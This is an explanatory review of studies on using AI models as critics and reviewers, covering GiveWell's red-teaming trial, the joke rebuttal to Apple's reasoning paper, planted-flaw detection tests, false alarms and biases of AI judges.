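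6. A final agent combines the results.

On water chlorination, the pipeline produced 31 critiques, of which 30 passed the checking stage and 28 survived the challenge. The whole run cost about $30 in model fees. The author compares this success rate of about 90% with GiveWell's 15–30%.

GiveWell's percentage is the share of critiques that its researchers thought worth pursuing, while the pipeline's is the share that its own filters let through. A pipeline whose filters approved everything would score 100%. By that measure, GiveWell's simple prompt would score 50–75%, because it kept 15 of 20 to 30 candidates. The author acknowledges that the pipeline's filters may be too permissive.

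Readers also suggested that any improvement might have come from the model, since GiveWell had preferred ChatGPT and the pipeline used Claude. In one copy of the discussion of *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, the author replies that any decent model would have produced the same result. Running both procedures on the same model would test this, but the author offers no such comparison.

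The other doubt was that GiveWell's findings might have leaked into the pipeline's analysis. The author replied that the model's training data ended too early for that to matter, that the checking stage didn't consult GiveWell, and that the pipeline found problems GiveWell had missed. But the material supplied to the pipeline included GiveWell's published AI critiques, which could have revealed some answers regardless of the model's training data, though they may have been used only for comparison. The new findings are better evidence against a leak, but someone other than the pipeline's author would need to confirm that they are new and important.

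The pipeline sensibly guards against fabrications like the invented focus groups by having a separate agent look for evidence for the objections that other agents think of. The author reports no invented citations, a claim that is easier to check than one about how useful the critiques are.

GiveWell researcher Brendan Phillips replied that GiveWell had also built a multi-agent system, in which most agents play different critical "personas" and a few control quality. He wrote that it performs better than the original procedure, but gave no figures.

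VentureBeat describes LLM Council, a weekend project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that works without a person relaying critiques between models. Four models answer the same question, then review each other's answers with the names removed. Hiding the names is a sensible precaution, given the label effects that Popov measured. However, GiveWell's experience suggests that letting a system act on its own critiques would be risky, because most of them may be useless.

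A reader asked whether GiveWell's researchers would have done better to spend the time on the literature themselves. Phillips answered that GiveWell hadn't rigorously compared the two, but its impression was that AI critique was worthwhile for less-studied areas, such as family planning, and not for well-studied ones. Phillips expected a preliminary AI review to be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026.

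By late summer there was little sign of this. In a podcast episode recorded on 21 August 2026, GiveWell said an AI model, under human oversight, catches errors in its cost-effectiveness models and saves staff tedious checking. It reported "more limited success" with AI critiques of its research. GiveWell would probably have reported more success if AI critique had become worthwhile almost everywhere, but a method with limited success could still be worth 75 minutes, so this doesn't refute the forecast. The contrast fits the idea that definite errors, such as a wrong formula, are easier to check than matters of judgement.

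### The joke rebuttal to Apple

GiveWell's researchers sorted the critiques before using them. In June 2025, an AI-drafted critique with serious mistakes reached the public and persuaded many people.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, on puzzles of increasing size. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero, which the researchers took as a sign of fundamental limits. Alex Lawsen, who worked on AI policy at the funder Open Philanthropy, responded with a short paper written partly by Claude Opus, which appeared as the lead author under the name "C. Opus".

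Opus and Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made one plainly correct objection, that Apple had included River Crossing puzzles with no solution and counted them as failures. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs.

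Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, confirmed the error and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the puzzle. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. A later version of Apple's paper leaves out the cases with six or more pairs. Apple's researchers note that most models had already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, so they stand by their main finding.

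The objection to Apple's other main puzzle was much weaker. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. Opus and Lawsen argued that the models had simply run out of space, because each can write only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). They estimated the number of tokens needed as:

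5(2^N − 1)² + C

Here 5 is the number of tokens per move and C is a constant. Apple's prompt asks for one complete list of moves in the final answer, plus a complete list for each possible solution the model explores while reasoning. Squaring the number of moves would make sense if the model had to write out the whole list again at every step, but the prompt doesn't require that. For eight disks, one list of 255 moves takes about 1,275 tokens, while the formula gives more than 325,000.

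Simple arithmetic shows that the paper's conclusion doesn't follow from its own formula. Without the constant, the formula allows at most six disks for a limit of 64,000 tokens and seven for a limit of 100,000. The paper instead gives 7–8 and 8, which match the sizes at which Apple's models began to fail.

Token limits do matter for the largest puzzles. At five tokens per move, a single list of the moves for 15 disks takes about 164,000 tokens, more than any of the limits. Apple's researchers later removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that with eight disks, the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255, long before they could have run out of tokens.

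Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether a lack of space explained the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Its success rate still fell sharply at around eight disks, so a lack of space can't be the whole explanation. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at four disks and often moved back and forth without finishing.

Opus and Lawsen's remaining evidence was that models could write a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They acknowledged that they had run too few trials for a firm result. Writing a well-known program is also a different skill from carrying out thousands of steps without a mistake. In a further reply, Pro and Dantas make this point in the abstract, which Economist Writing Every Day quotes in *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025).

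The acknowledgements include thanks to two more models, o3 and Gemini 2.5, for helpful comments, and to people who noticed mismatched brackets in an earlier draft. If the thanks to the models are serious, at least three models worked on the text and the faulty formula still remained.

Lawsen later explained that the paper was a joke and full of errors, as The Decoder reported, but by then it had spread widely. Three days after the date on the paper, 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple's LLM 'reasoning collapse' study* (2025) presented it as a "detailed rebuttal". The article also made some of the evidence look stronger. Opus and Lawsen quote a model that stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long", but in 9to5Mac's version it stopped "to save tokens". That wording fits the argument about limits much better.

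In *Anthropic fires back*, the trade publication RCR Wireless first attributed the paper to the company Anthropic because it misread the entry for the lead author. It corrected the attribution but kept its account of the arguments, noting that they hadn't changed. Keeping the account was reasonable, since a paper written as a joke can contain a correct objection, but the correction didn't separate the correct objection from the faulty ones.

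The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, considered Apple's paper basically correct. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he complained that people were still circulating the critique, which he called an "error-ridden joke", as a genuine refutation. People on both sides tended to judge the critique as a whole, although its objections varied widely in quality. Someone who did the same when relaying it would have either dismissed its valid objection about impossible puzzles or accepted its faulty formula.

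Lawsen was surprised to learn that the intended satire was "indistinguishable from what many people are aiming to pass off as legit". In a passage quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, Lawsen recalls hearing from a researcher who regularly has to review conference submissions of about this quality.

### What case reports cannot show

None of these accounts has a control group. If GiveWell's researchers had spent the 75 minutes reading studies or talking to a colleague, they might have found more than one new issue per area, or none.

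GiveWell's work on seasonal malaria medicine comes closest to comparing an AI critic with human reviewers. While the AI trial was under way, a human team spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring, implementation and cost of the same programmes. The critic model raised some of the same concerns with far less human effort. But GiveWell doesn't report how many of the team's concerns the model missed, so its detection rate can't be calculated.

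GiveWell's researchers both filtered the critiques and decided which were useful. They knew the subject better than almost anyone, so they could judge well whether an objection misread their work. But they were judging criticism of their own organisation's research, and may have found it easier to recognise concerns they already had. Eleven of the 17 issues they selected were familiar. Some of the rejected 85% may have been correct objections that seemed strange or unimportant to people used to thinking about the programme in a particular way.

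The choice of cases can also mislead, so nobody can use the cases people write about to estimate how often AI critics succeed. GiveWell picked its six areas partly because the teams were interested and had time to take part. The Apple rebuttal went viral, while thousands of dull or useless AI critiques were presumably never published.

A fairer trial would randomly assign some reports to 75 minutes of AI-assisted review and others to 75 minutes of ordinary research. Outside specialists would then grade all the objections without knowing which method produced them. GiveWell published the full AI output for each area in its trial, so specialists could still regrade the rejected critiques.

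## Tests with known flaws

A test with planted flaws can produce a detection rate, which GiveWell's trial couldn't. Researchers introduce an error into a finished text, ask a critic model to review it, and count how often the critic reports the error. In the bus report, they might change the purchase price in one paragraph and leave the correct figure in a table.

Tests with planted flaws measure detection well because the experimenters know exactly what they changed. They are much worse at showing whether the critic's other objections are right. A critic model that lists fifty complaints, including the planted flaw, gets the same detection rate as one that lists only the planted flaw. To measure false alarms, experimenters must also have the critic review the unaltered text and have someone judge each objection, because the original may have real flaws.

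### Early tests and CriticGPT

*Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, describes a small early experiment in which Liu and Shah put one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers. Language models found 7 of the errors. Human reviewers can do much worse. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified an inserted flaw.

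*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test at OpenAI that built on Saunders and colleagues' work on summaries. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to find bugs in code ChatGPT had written. Contractors added subtle bugs to the code and described each one. To keep the bugs difficult, the researchers asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

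Contractors from the same pool also reviewed code without AI help. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and partly because the contractors didn't know some of the software libraries. They added that some people could surely beat the models.

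Both models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than the contractors. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating many candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest score:

score = predicted human rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

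A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which were more thorough but contained more false or trivial objections. When a contractor edited CriticGPT's critique, the result had a better balance than either model's critiques alone. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and had fewer invented problems, which is good evidence that a competent person who edits a critique before passing it on improves the result.

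CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second person re-rated the answer after reading the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person substantially lowered the rating because of a problem the critique had identified. When people re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6%. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading a critique.

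### Which flaws critics find

More recent tests cover whole research papers, which are closer to the reports that people ask models to review. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. They kept one clean copy of each paper and made three altered copies, usually with four errors each.

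The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics or general problems, and ranged from subtle to blatant. One paper reported a 200-fold speed-up that cut a calculation from about 13 hours to 4 minutes. The altered copy gave 6 minutes, which is inconsistent with a 200-fold speed-up. Another altered abstract mentioned 140 dwarf galaxies, although the paper studied 14.

The researchers tested twelve systems. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed the papers with a one-sentence prompt and with nearly 6,000 words of instructions. So did Claude Code, which lets Claude Opus 4.7 run programs and open files. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, divides the work among models from three companies, checks calculations with code and looks up cited papers. The other three were existing AI reviewers. They found these shares of the planted errors:

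| System | Citations (astro) | Numbers (astro) | Maths (astro) | General (astro) | All (astro) | All (machine learning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22% | 80% | 74% | 67% | 60% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9% | 56% | 33% | 49% | 37% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% | 72% |
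| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37% | 51% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 9% | 42% | 19% | 44% | 29% | 34% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% | 73% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% | 77% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 9% | 53% | 50% | 51% | 41% | not tested |
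| OpenReviewer-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| PaperAudit-Bench | 0% | 7% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 3% |

With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found at least five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two systems in the table, which use small models trained specifically for reviewing, found almost none. Most of the totals have a margin of error of 5 to 9 percentage points, so small gaps between systems are weak evidence of a real difference.

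Citation errors in astrophysics were the hardest to find, because a reader often can't spot them without opening the cited paper. Claude Code could download papers but never did, even with the long instructions. Skepthical always looks up the cited papers, and it found 47% of these errors, while the next best system found 27%. On the machine-learning papers, three other systems found 58–60% of the citation errors and Skepthical found 53%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that this field's literature is already well represented in the models. For a report on a less familiar subject, a relay should probably give the critic model the sources and check that it opens them.

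Blatant errors were generally easier to find than subtle ones, except among general problems. There, the capable systems found 54% of cosmetic slips, such as typos, in astrophysics papers and 71% in machine learning papers, but only 41% and 45% of more serious problems, such as a reference to evidence that appears nowhere in the paper.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether critics catch the flaws that matter most. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro map the claims, evidence and methods in 257 AI papers as a network. A language model then wrote contradictions at different distances from each paper's main claims, measured by the number of links to the nearest one. This gave 1,164 altered copies, each with one contradiction.

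The researchers' own review system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, outlines the paper, takes detailed notes, and then writes the review. They generated four reviews of each copy and counted a contradiction as found if any of the four reported it. The system caught more than 70% of contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the best of three older systems.

Every system was generally worse at finding contradictions further from the main claims. This pattern is helpful when one model reviews another's analysis, because errors in central claims are more likely to change the conclusion. But these errors may be easier to find only because papers tend to repeat their main claims in several places.

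Missing information is harder to notice than a contradiction. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers, some by deleting information. GPT-5.5 caught 71 in its better configuration, while a commercial tool called Reviewer3 caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. One of the seven removed a paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would then ask whether the researchers had left out unfavourable results, but no system did. The bus report's missing battery costs are a similar omission.

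Litvak's results also support using a different model for a second opinion. Together, the systems caught 22 more errors than the best single system, while running the same model three times caught no additional errors. The different systems still tended to miss some of the same errors. If the eleven systems in the paper's ranking had missed errors independently, the expected number missed by all of them would have been about 0.02.

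Zubeldia and colleagues measured this overlap on the astrophysics papers by comparing six reviewers, two of which combined the findings of all three single models. Correlations between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, similar to many of those on exam questions. Skepthical and Claude Code with the long instructions both performed well overall, but their correlation was only 0.27, so using both would catch noticeably more flaws than using either alone.

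### False alarms

In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 objections, about 51 per paper, and caught 71 errors. With its reasoning turned off, it made 704 objections and caught 66. Nobody checked the remaining objections, so they could be mostly false alarms or mostly real faults in the original papers.

Zubeldia and colleagues checked the objections raised to their clean copies. GPT-4.1 extracted the definite objections from each review and left out vague or debatable ones. Code or other AI models then labelled each objection correct, false or ambiguous. For most systems, fewer than 10% were labelled false.

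That result measures something different from GiveWell's far worse-sounding figure of about 85% useless critiques. GiveWell rejected objections that were true but unimportant, while Zubeldia and colleagues counted only definite objections that were clearly wrong. A critic could do well on their measure and still waste most of a relay's time with unimportant objections.

Objections about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the frontier systems, 30% of them were judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. The true figures may be lower, because the researchers used Skepthical's mathematics module to judge these objections, and it may have rejected some valid ones. In Skepthical's own reviews, that module had identified only 7 of the 31 planted maths errors that the reviews caught.

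The researchers also tried a 471-word prompt that told the models which four kinds of error to look for, with a brief example of each. Its results on the astrophysics papers show the trade-off between finding more errors and raising more false alarms:

| Model | One sentence | 471 words | 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% found, 9% false | 69% found, 17% false | 61% found, 3% false |
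| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% found, 1% false | 53% found, 19% false | 53% found, 5% false |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% found, 7% false | 21% found, 27% false | 37% found, 6% false |

"Found" is the share of planted errors that the model reported, and "false" is the share of its definite objections to clean copies that were clearly wrong. The 471-word prompt helped every model find more errors, but it also made a larger share of their objections false. The longest prompt also explains how to check each kind of error. Claude found as many errors with it as with the 471-word prompt, and far fewer of its objections were false.

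The trade-off isn't fixed, but long instructions don't always improve it. On the machine-learning papers, critics found more errors with the longest prompt than with the 471-word one, with a similar range of false alarms (11–23%). Telling a critic what to check can greatly change the result, though rewording a request may matter little, as in *Style over Substance?*.

Skepthical's advantage also depends on the prompt it is compared with. GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt found 69% of the astrophysics errors and Skepthical found 71%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But 17% of GPT-5.5's definite objections were false, compared with 3% of Skepthical's. Skepthical cost $2.41 per paper, while a single request to a model cost about 50 cents. Much of the benefit of the extra spending was therefore fewer false objections.

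A critic model's overall recommendations don't reliably show how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a model reviews unaltered articles from leading journals, and three-quarters of its reviews recommend major revision or rejection. Some of those recommendations may be justified, because published articles can have serious faults, and an editor may accept a paper despite a weakness that a reviewer reasonably wants fixed. Finding out how many were mistaken requires checking the reasons in each review.

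Even if every reason were sound, such recommendations would not help much in identifying unusually bad articles, because most good articles receive them too. A relay should look at the specific objections instead.

Authors can help judge those objections. Teo and colleagues let researchers upload their own manuscripts and mark comments they agreed or disagreed with. The researchers marked 82 of the weaknesses the system raised and agreed with 56, or 68%. Authors know their work well but may resist criticism of it, and they chose which comments to mark, so 68% is only a rough estimate of the system's precision.

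In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI reviewers failed to detect errors and described figures that nobody had given them.

### When an AI decides what counts as found

In these large tests, another language model usually decides whether a review found the flaw, for example whether "the cost comparison is unclear" counts as finding a wrong price. Zubeldia and colleagues used three AI judges from different companies and took the majority verdict. One of the researchers then judged the reviews of a single astrophysics paper without seeing their verdicts or knowing which system wrote each review.

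The researcher and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions, a kappa of 0.91. In all five disagreements, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected, which raised the detection rate from 31.1% to 34.8%. This is reassuring, though it covers only one paper and one human judge. No human checked the false-alarm verdicts, which are probably less reliable. The AI judges' verdicts correlated at 0.90 or higher on detection, but at only 0.32 to 0.58 on general objections to clean papers.

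Teo and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model as the judge, and it made mistakes in the other direction, undercounting detections. When given reviews of unaltered papers, it correctly classified 99.9% of them as not having caught a planted contradiction. But it recognised only 86.8% of the cases where their system had caught one. If a system's true detection rate were 80%, the rate measured with this judge would be about 69%.

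Litvak's AI agent first tried overly simple ways of matching objections to planted errors. Litvak corrected this but checked only a few of the final matches by hand. These problems are too small to explain the gap between 30 and 71 errors, but they are another reason not to rank systems that are a few points apart.

### Why the rates differ so much

Dycke and Gurevych (2026) found that planting flaws in a paper's research logic had no significant effect on AI reviews, whereas GPT-5.5 found 81% of the errors in the machine-learning papers. These results may differ because the studies used different models, prompts, flaws and measures. Dycke and Gurevych first released their work in 2025, before GPT-5.5 existed, and they measured whether the reviews changed, not whether a review reported a particular error.

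Detection rates can vary widely on the same papers depending on the model and prompt. On the astrophysics set, Zubeldia and colleagues' three single models had rates from 12% to 61% across the one-sentence and long prompts. A lower rate in one test than in another therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its flaws were harder to find.

GPT-5.5 did fairly well in both tests, catching 66–71% of the errors in Litvak's test and 60–81% of those planted by Zubeldia and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42% of the errors in Litvak's test, but between 11% and 51% in the other, depending on the prompt and field. A newer model isn't necessarily better at reviewing. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors and made 227 objections, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 60 and made 356.

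Teo and colleagues faced a similar problem in explaining why their system did so well. It used Claude, while the older systems used OpenAI's models, so they reran one of the older systems with Claude Sonnet 4. It improved considerably, and they attributed this to the model alone. But the rerun also removed a limit on how much of the paper the system could read. The original system used only about 6,500 tokens of input per paper, so it could not find contradictions in the parts it cut off. Their new system still did much better than the rerun, which is more convincing evidence that its design helped.

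### Are planted flaws like real ones?

Teo and colleagues also tested their system on papers withdrawn from a public archive because of errors. The system raised a problem similar to the stated reason for withdrawal in 26% of cases, and one that matched it exactly in 16%. Both figures are far below its rate of more than 70% on contradictions in main claims.

Some planted contradictions were probably easier to detect because they stood out. People who read 50 of them rated 34% as not fitting the surrounding sentences, though only 8% as obviously AI-written. But the gap between 70% and 26% can't be attributed to planting alone, because most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning. The stated reasons for withdrawal were also sometimes vague. One notice cited a flaw in "Lemma 9", a step in a proof, and the system questioned whether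 that lemma was correct, but the AI judge didn't count this as an exact match.

Planted flaws can also be harder to spot than real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble spotting the inserted bugs than the natural bugs in their test, which included only natural bugs that a person had already caught. Errors in withdrawn papers also had to be noticed by someone first. Any collection of known real errors leaves out those that nobody has noticed, which are the ones a critic in a relay would be most useful for finding.

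A critic's detection rate depends as much on the mix of flaws as on their difficulty. Suppose a critic finds 80% of wrong numbers and 20% of omissions. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would find 50% of the flaws. If real reports contain four omissions for every wrong number, it would find only 32% (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20%). Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows the real mix for research papers. The mix for policy reports is probably different.

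Zubeldia and colleagues chose not to test for missing controls, inadequate experiments or questions of interpretation, because these rarely have a clear right answer. Their results are so more relevant to a wrong price in the bus report than to its choice of time horizon. Someone who often commissions similar reports could plant a few typical flaws, including omissions, in a report they know well and see which ones their own critic model finds. Ten flaws would give only a rough detection rate, but the rate would apply to the kind of report they commission.

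## Experiments on bias and inconsistency in AI critics

Experimenters plant flaws in a text to find out which errors a critic model misses. To test for bias, they keep the content the same, change something that shouldn't matter, such as the supposed author, and check whether the verdict changes.

Suppose a critic model gives the bus report 7 out of 10 when the cover names the city's transport office and 6 when it names ChatGPT. The difference could come from bias, or the critic's scores could vary even when it rereads the same version. Good experiments therefore repeat some reviews with nothing changed. Most of these experiments compare scores or preferences, so they show less about how the written critiques change.

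### Models reviewing their own work

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own text, or text by models in the same family, above equally good text by others. It is hard to measure separately from real differences in quality, because a strong model that picks its own answer over a weak model's is usually right.

Some researchers therefore count only cases where a judge picks its own answer over a better one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this still overstates the bias. A model that got a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it, and may pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They therefore replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and count only the difference in how often the judge picks each one as self-preference.

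When four earlier studies were rerun this way, the judges' difficulty with hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some favouritism remained. Gemma 2 9B picked its own inferior answer 43.5% of the time, 22.9 points more often than another model's equally inferior answer. Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answers to reading-comprehension questions 33.5% of the time, but picked other models' wrong answers even more often. Most of these models are small and old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

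In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models on material with no writing style to recognise. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story ideas from a list of 200, and all ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's among the best. Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points below the others.

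Two of the judges barely distinguished between selections. After excluding them and adjusting for the quality of each model's selections, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.003 points. This is good evidence that models don't automatically favour their own choices. But the researchers had removed the prose, the most obvious clue a model could use to recognise its own work. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites one study that found a preference for the judge's own model family even after adjusting for quality, and another that found this preference when judges used a rubric.

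AI reviewers might also favour AI-written text in general. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated several rounds of review and revision, and its AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above human-written ones. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) examined real conference reviews and found that fully AI-written reviews gave substantially higher scores to papers of every quality. The apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers disappeared once the researchers accounted for paper quality, so general leniency may explain much of it.

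*LLM-REVal* also describes a bias that could matter more for reviews of written analysis. Even after repeated revision, its AI reviewers kept rejecting certain human-written papers, including ones that exposed failures or unfairness in AI models. Human reviewers had given these papers average scores of 4.5 to 6.5, and the ICLR conference had accepted several of them. If this pattern extends to other subjects, a critic model may be too hard on a report whose main finding is that something doesn't work.

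### The order of two texts

Anyone who asks a model whether a revised report is better than the old one has to put one of them first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four AI judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The other two judges fell in between.

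A verdict that stays the same when the two answers are swapped is more likely to be right, but it is still often wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' stable verdicts matched the reference answer 60–69% of the time, compared with 47–51% for verdicts that flipped. Accuracy on flipped verdicts has to be near 50%, because when the winner changes with the order, exactly one of the two verdicts is right.

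*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found strong order effects in small models and almost none in models that reason before answering. It tested models on multiple-choice questions and questions about several documents, not on reviews. Norman and colleagues switched off this reasoning in their study of 21 judges, and found that GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 favoured one position, choosing it about 58% and 59% of the time. Leaving reasoning on is probably worth the extra cost.

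The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and accept a winner only if both verdicts agree. Norman and colleagues cite a study in which correcting for order raised judges' consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. However, in *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping the order lowered every model's accuracy on one test, by 4 to 13 percentage points. One possible reason is that contradictory verdicts count as no verdict, which is scored as an error if the test doesn't allow ties. For a relay, a contradiction is still useful because it suggests that the judge can't reliably tell the two drafts apart.

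### Length and style

Older studies found that AI judges prefer long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this. For each of the 21 judges, the correlation between how much longer an answer was and whether it won was below 0.011. But the answers also differed in content, so the study didn't isolate the effect of length. If the longer answers were often worse, the judges could prefer length and the correlation could still be near zero.

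Length can make a critique look better reasoned than it is. In a July 2026 study, *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the reasoning in peer reviews from 1 to 5. The model gave reviews by an AI system an average of 3.50 and human reviews 2.86. The AI reviews were longer, and differences in length and conference explained 74% of the gap. The model never saw the papers under review, so it couldn't tell whether the criticism was correct.

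Formatting has a clearer effect. *Judging the Judges* compared plain answers with versions in markdown, which adds headings, bold text and bullet points. People preferred the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges preferred it 73–97% of the time. The human figure is a useful baseline because good formatting can make a text easier to read. Asking the judges to reason step by step before judging cut the measured bias by 21% in one model and 28% in another. Removing the formatting from both drafts before comparing them is easier.

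AI reviewers in *Style over Substance?* rewarded confident wording, which is harder to remove. A relay who tells the writer model to sound more certain may therefore raise the score without improving the report.

### Stated authorship and AI use

Chae and colleagues also tested whether a label alone could change a score. They took selections that a judge had rated about equally and showed each one twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". One of the two labels was always false. The selections averaged about 4.9 out of 7 when labeled as the judge's own and 4.5 when labeled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to work labeled as their own.

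This effect is more consistent than the one Popov measured for file names, which changed direction from text to text. Hiding the author's identity removes this effect completely and takes no extra work, so a relay should avoid telling a critic model "here is your draft" or "another AI wrote this".

Many conferences now require authors to state how they used AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, November 2026) tested how these statements affect a paper's rating. The researchers took 150 papers submitted to ICLR and changed only the section on AI use. The disclosed use ranged from none, to help with writing, code or research, to an AI agent that ran the experiments, to an AI that did everything. Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews.

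Disclosing help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any reviewer. The average changes were between −0.07 and +0.13 points on a ten-point scale. The two stronger statements did lower ratings. The table gives the change for the five language models, compared with a statement that the authors used no AI:

| Reviewer | AI agent, rating only | AI agent, after writing a review | AI did everything, rating only | AI did everything, after writing a review |
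|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

Among these models, the penalty for using an agent was statistically significant only for Sonnet and Argon. The sixth reviewer, a specialised model called Jev, also penalised agent use. Writing a review before giving a rating shrank the penalty in nine of the ten comparisons, most for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Perhaps the label has less influence on a model that has just described a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

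Even a small penalty can change a decision. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers as rated by one AI reviewer. For the reviewers with a significant penalty, the share of accepted papers that were then rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher when an agent was disclosed than when the review was repeated.

One argument for the penalty is that experiments run by an agent may contain more mistakes that the paper doesn't reveal. Leysen and colleagues reply that such doubt should make a reviewer examine the evidence, not lower the rating of an otherwise identical paper. That seems right for a relay, who needs specific objections. The simplest solution is to delete the disclosure from the copy sent to the critic model and keep it in the published report.

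The same paper cites studies in which AI reviewers gave identical manuscripts higher ratings when the authors came from prestigious institutions, though at least one study didn't find this effect. Other text inside a document can also influence an AI reviewer.

### Attention to marginal detail

A critic model that treats all authors equally can still focus too much on details. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) had four recent GPT and Claude models review 800 conference papers with appendices of at least 15 pages. About half or more of the models' objections drew on the appendix. The average was 62% for the ICLR papers, compared with 8.4% in human reviews of papers from ICLR 2021 to 2024.

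The 62% includes objections that draw on both the appendix and the main text, such as objections that the two contradict each other. Only 14% of the models' objections concerned the appendix alone, compared with 4% of the human ones. The main text of such papers is usually about ten pages, so the appendix makes up most of the document. The models seem to treat every page alike, while people concentrate on the pages that contain the main argument.

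A bigger problem may be how little the models' reviews covered the opening pages. Human reviewers often questioned how a paper framed its problem and why it mattered, but the models' reviews almost never included such criticism. A critic model might check every tyre price in the bus report's appendix but not whether the city should have considered trams.

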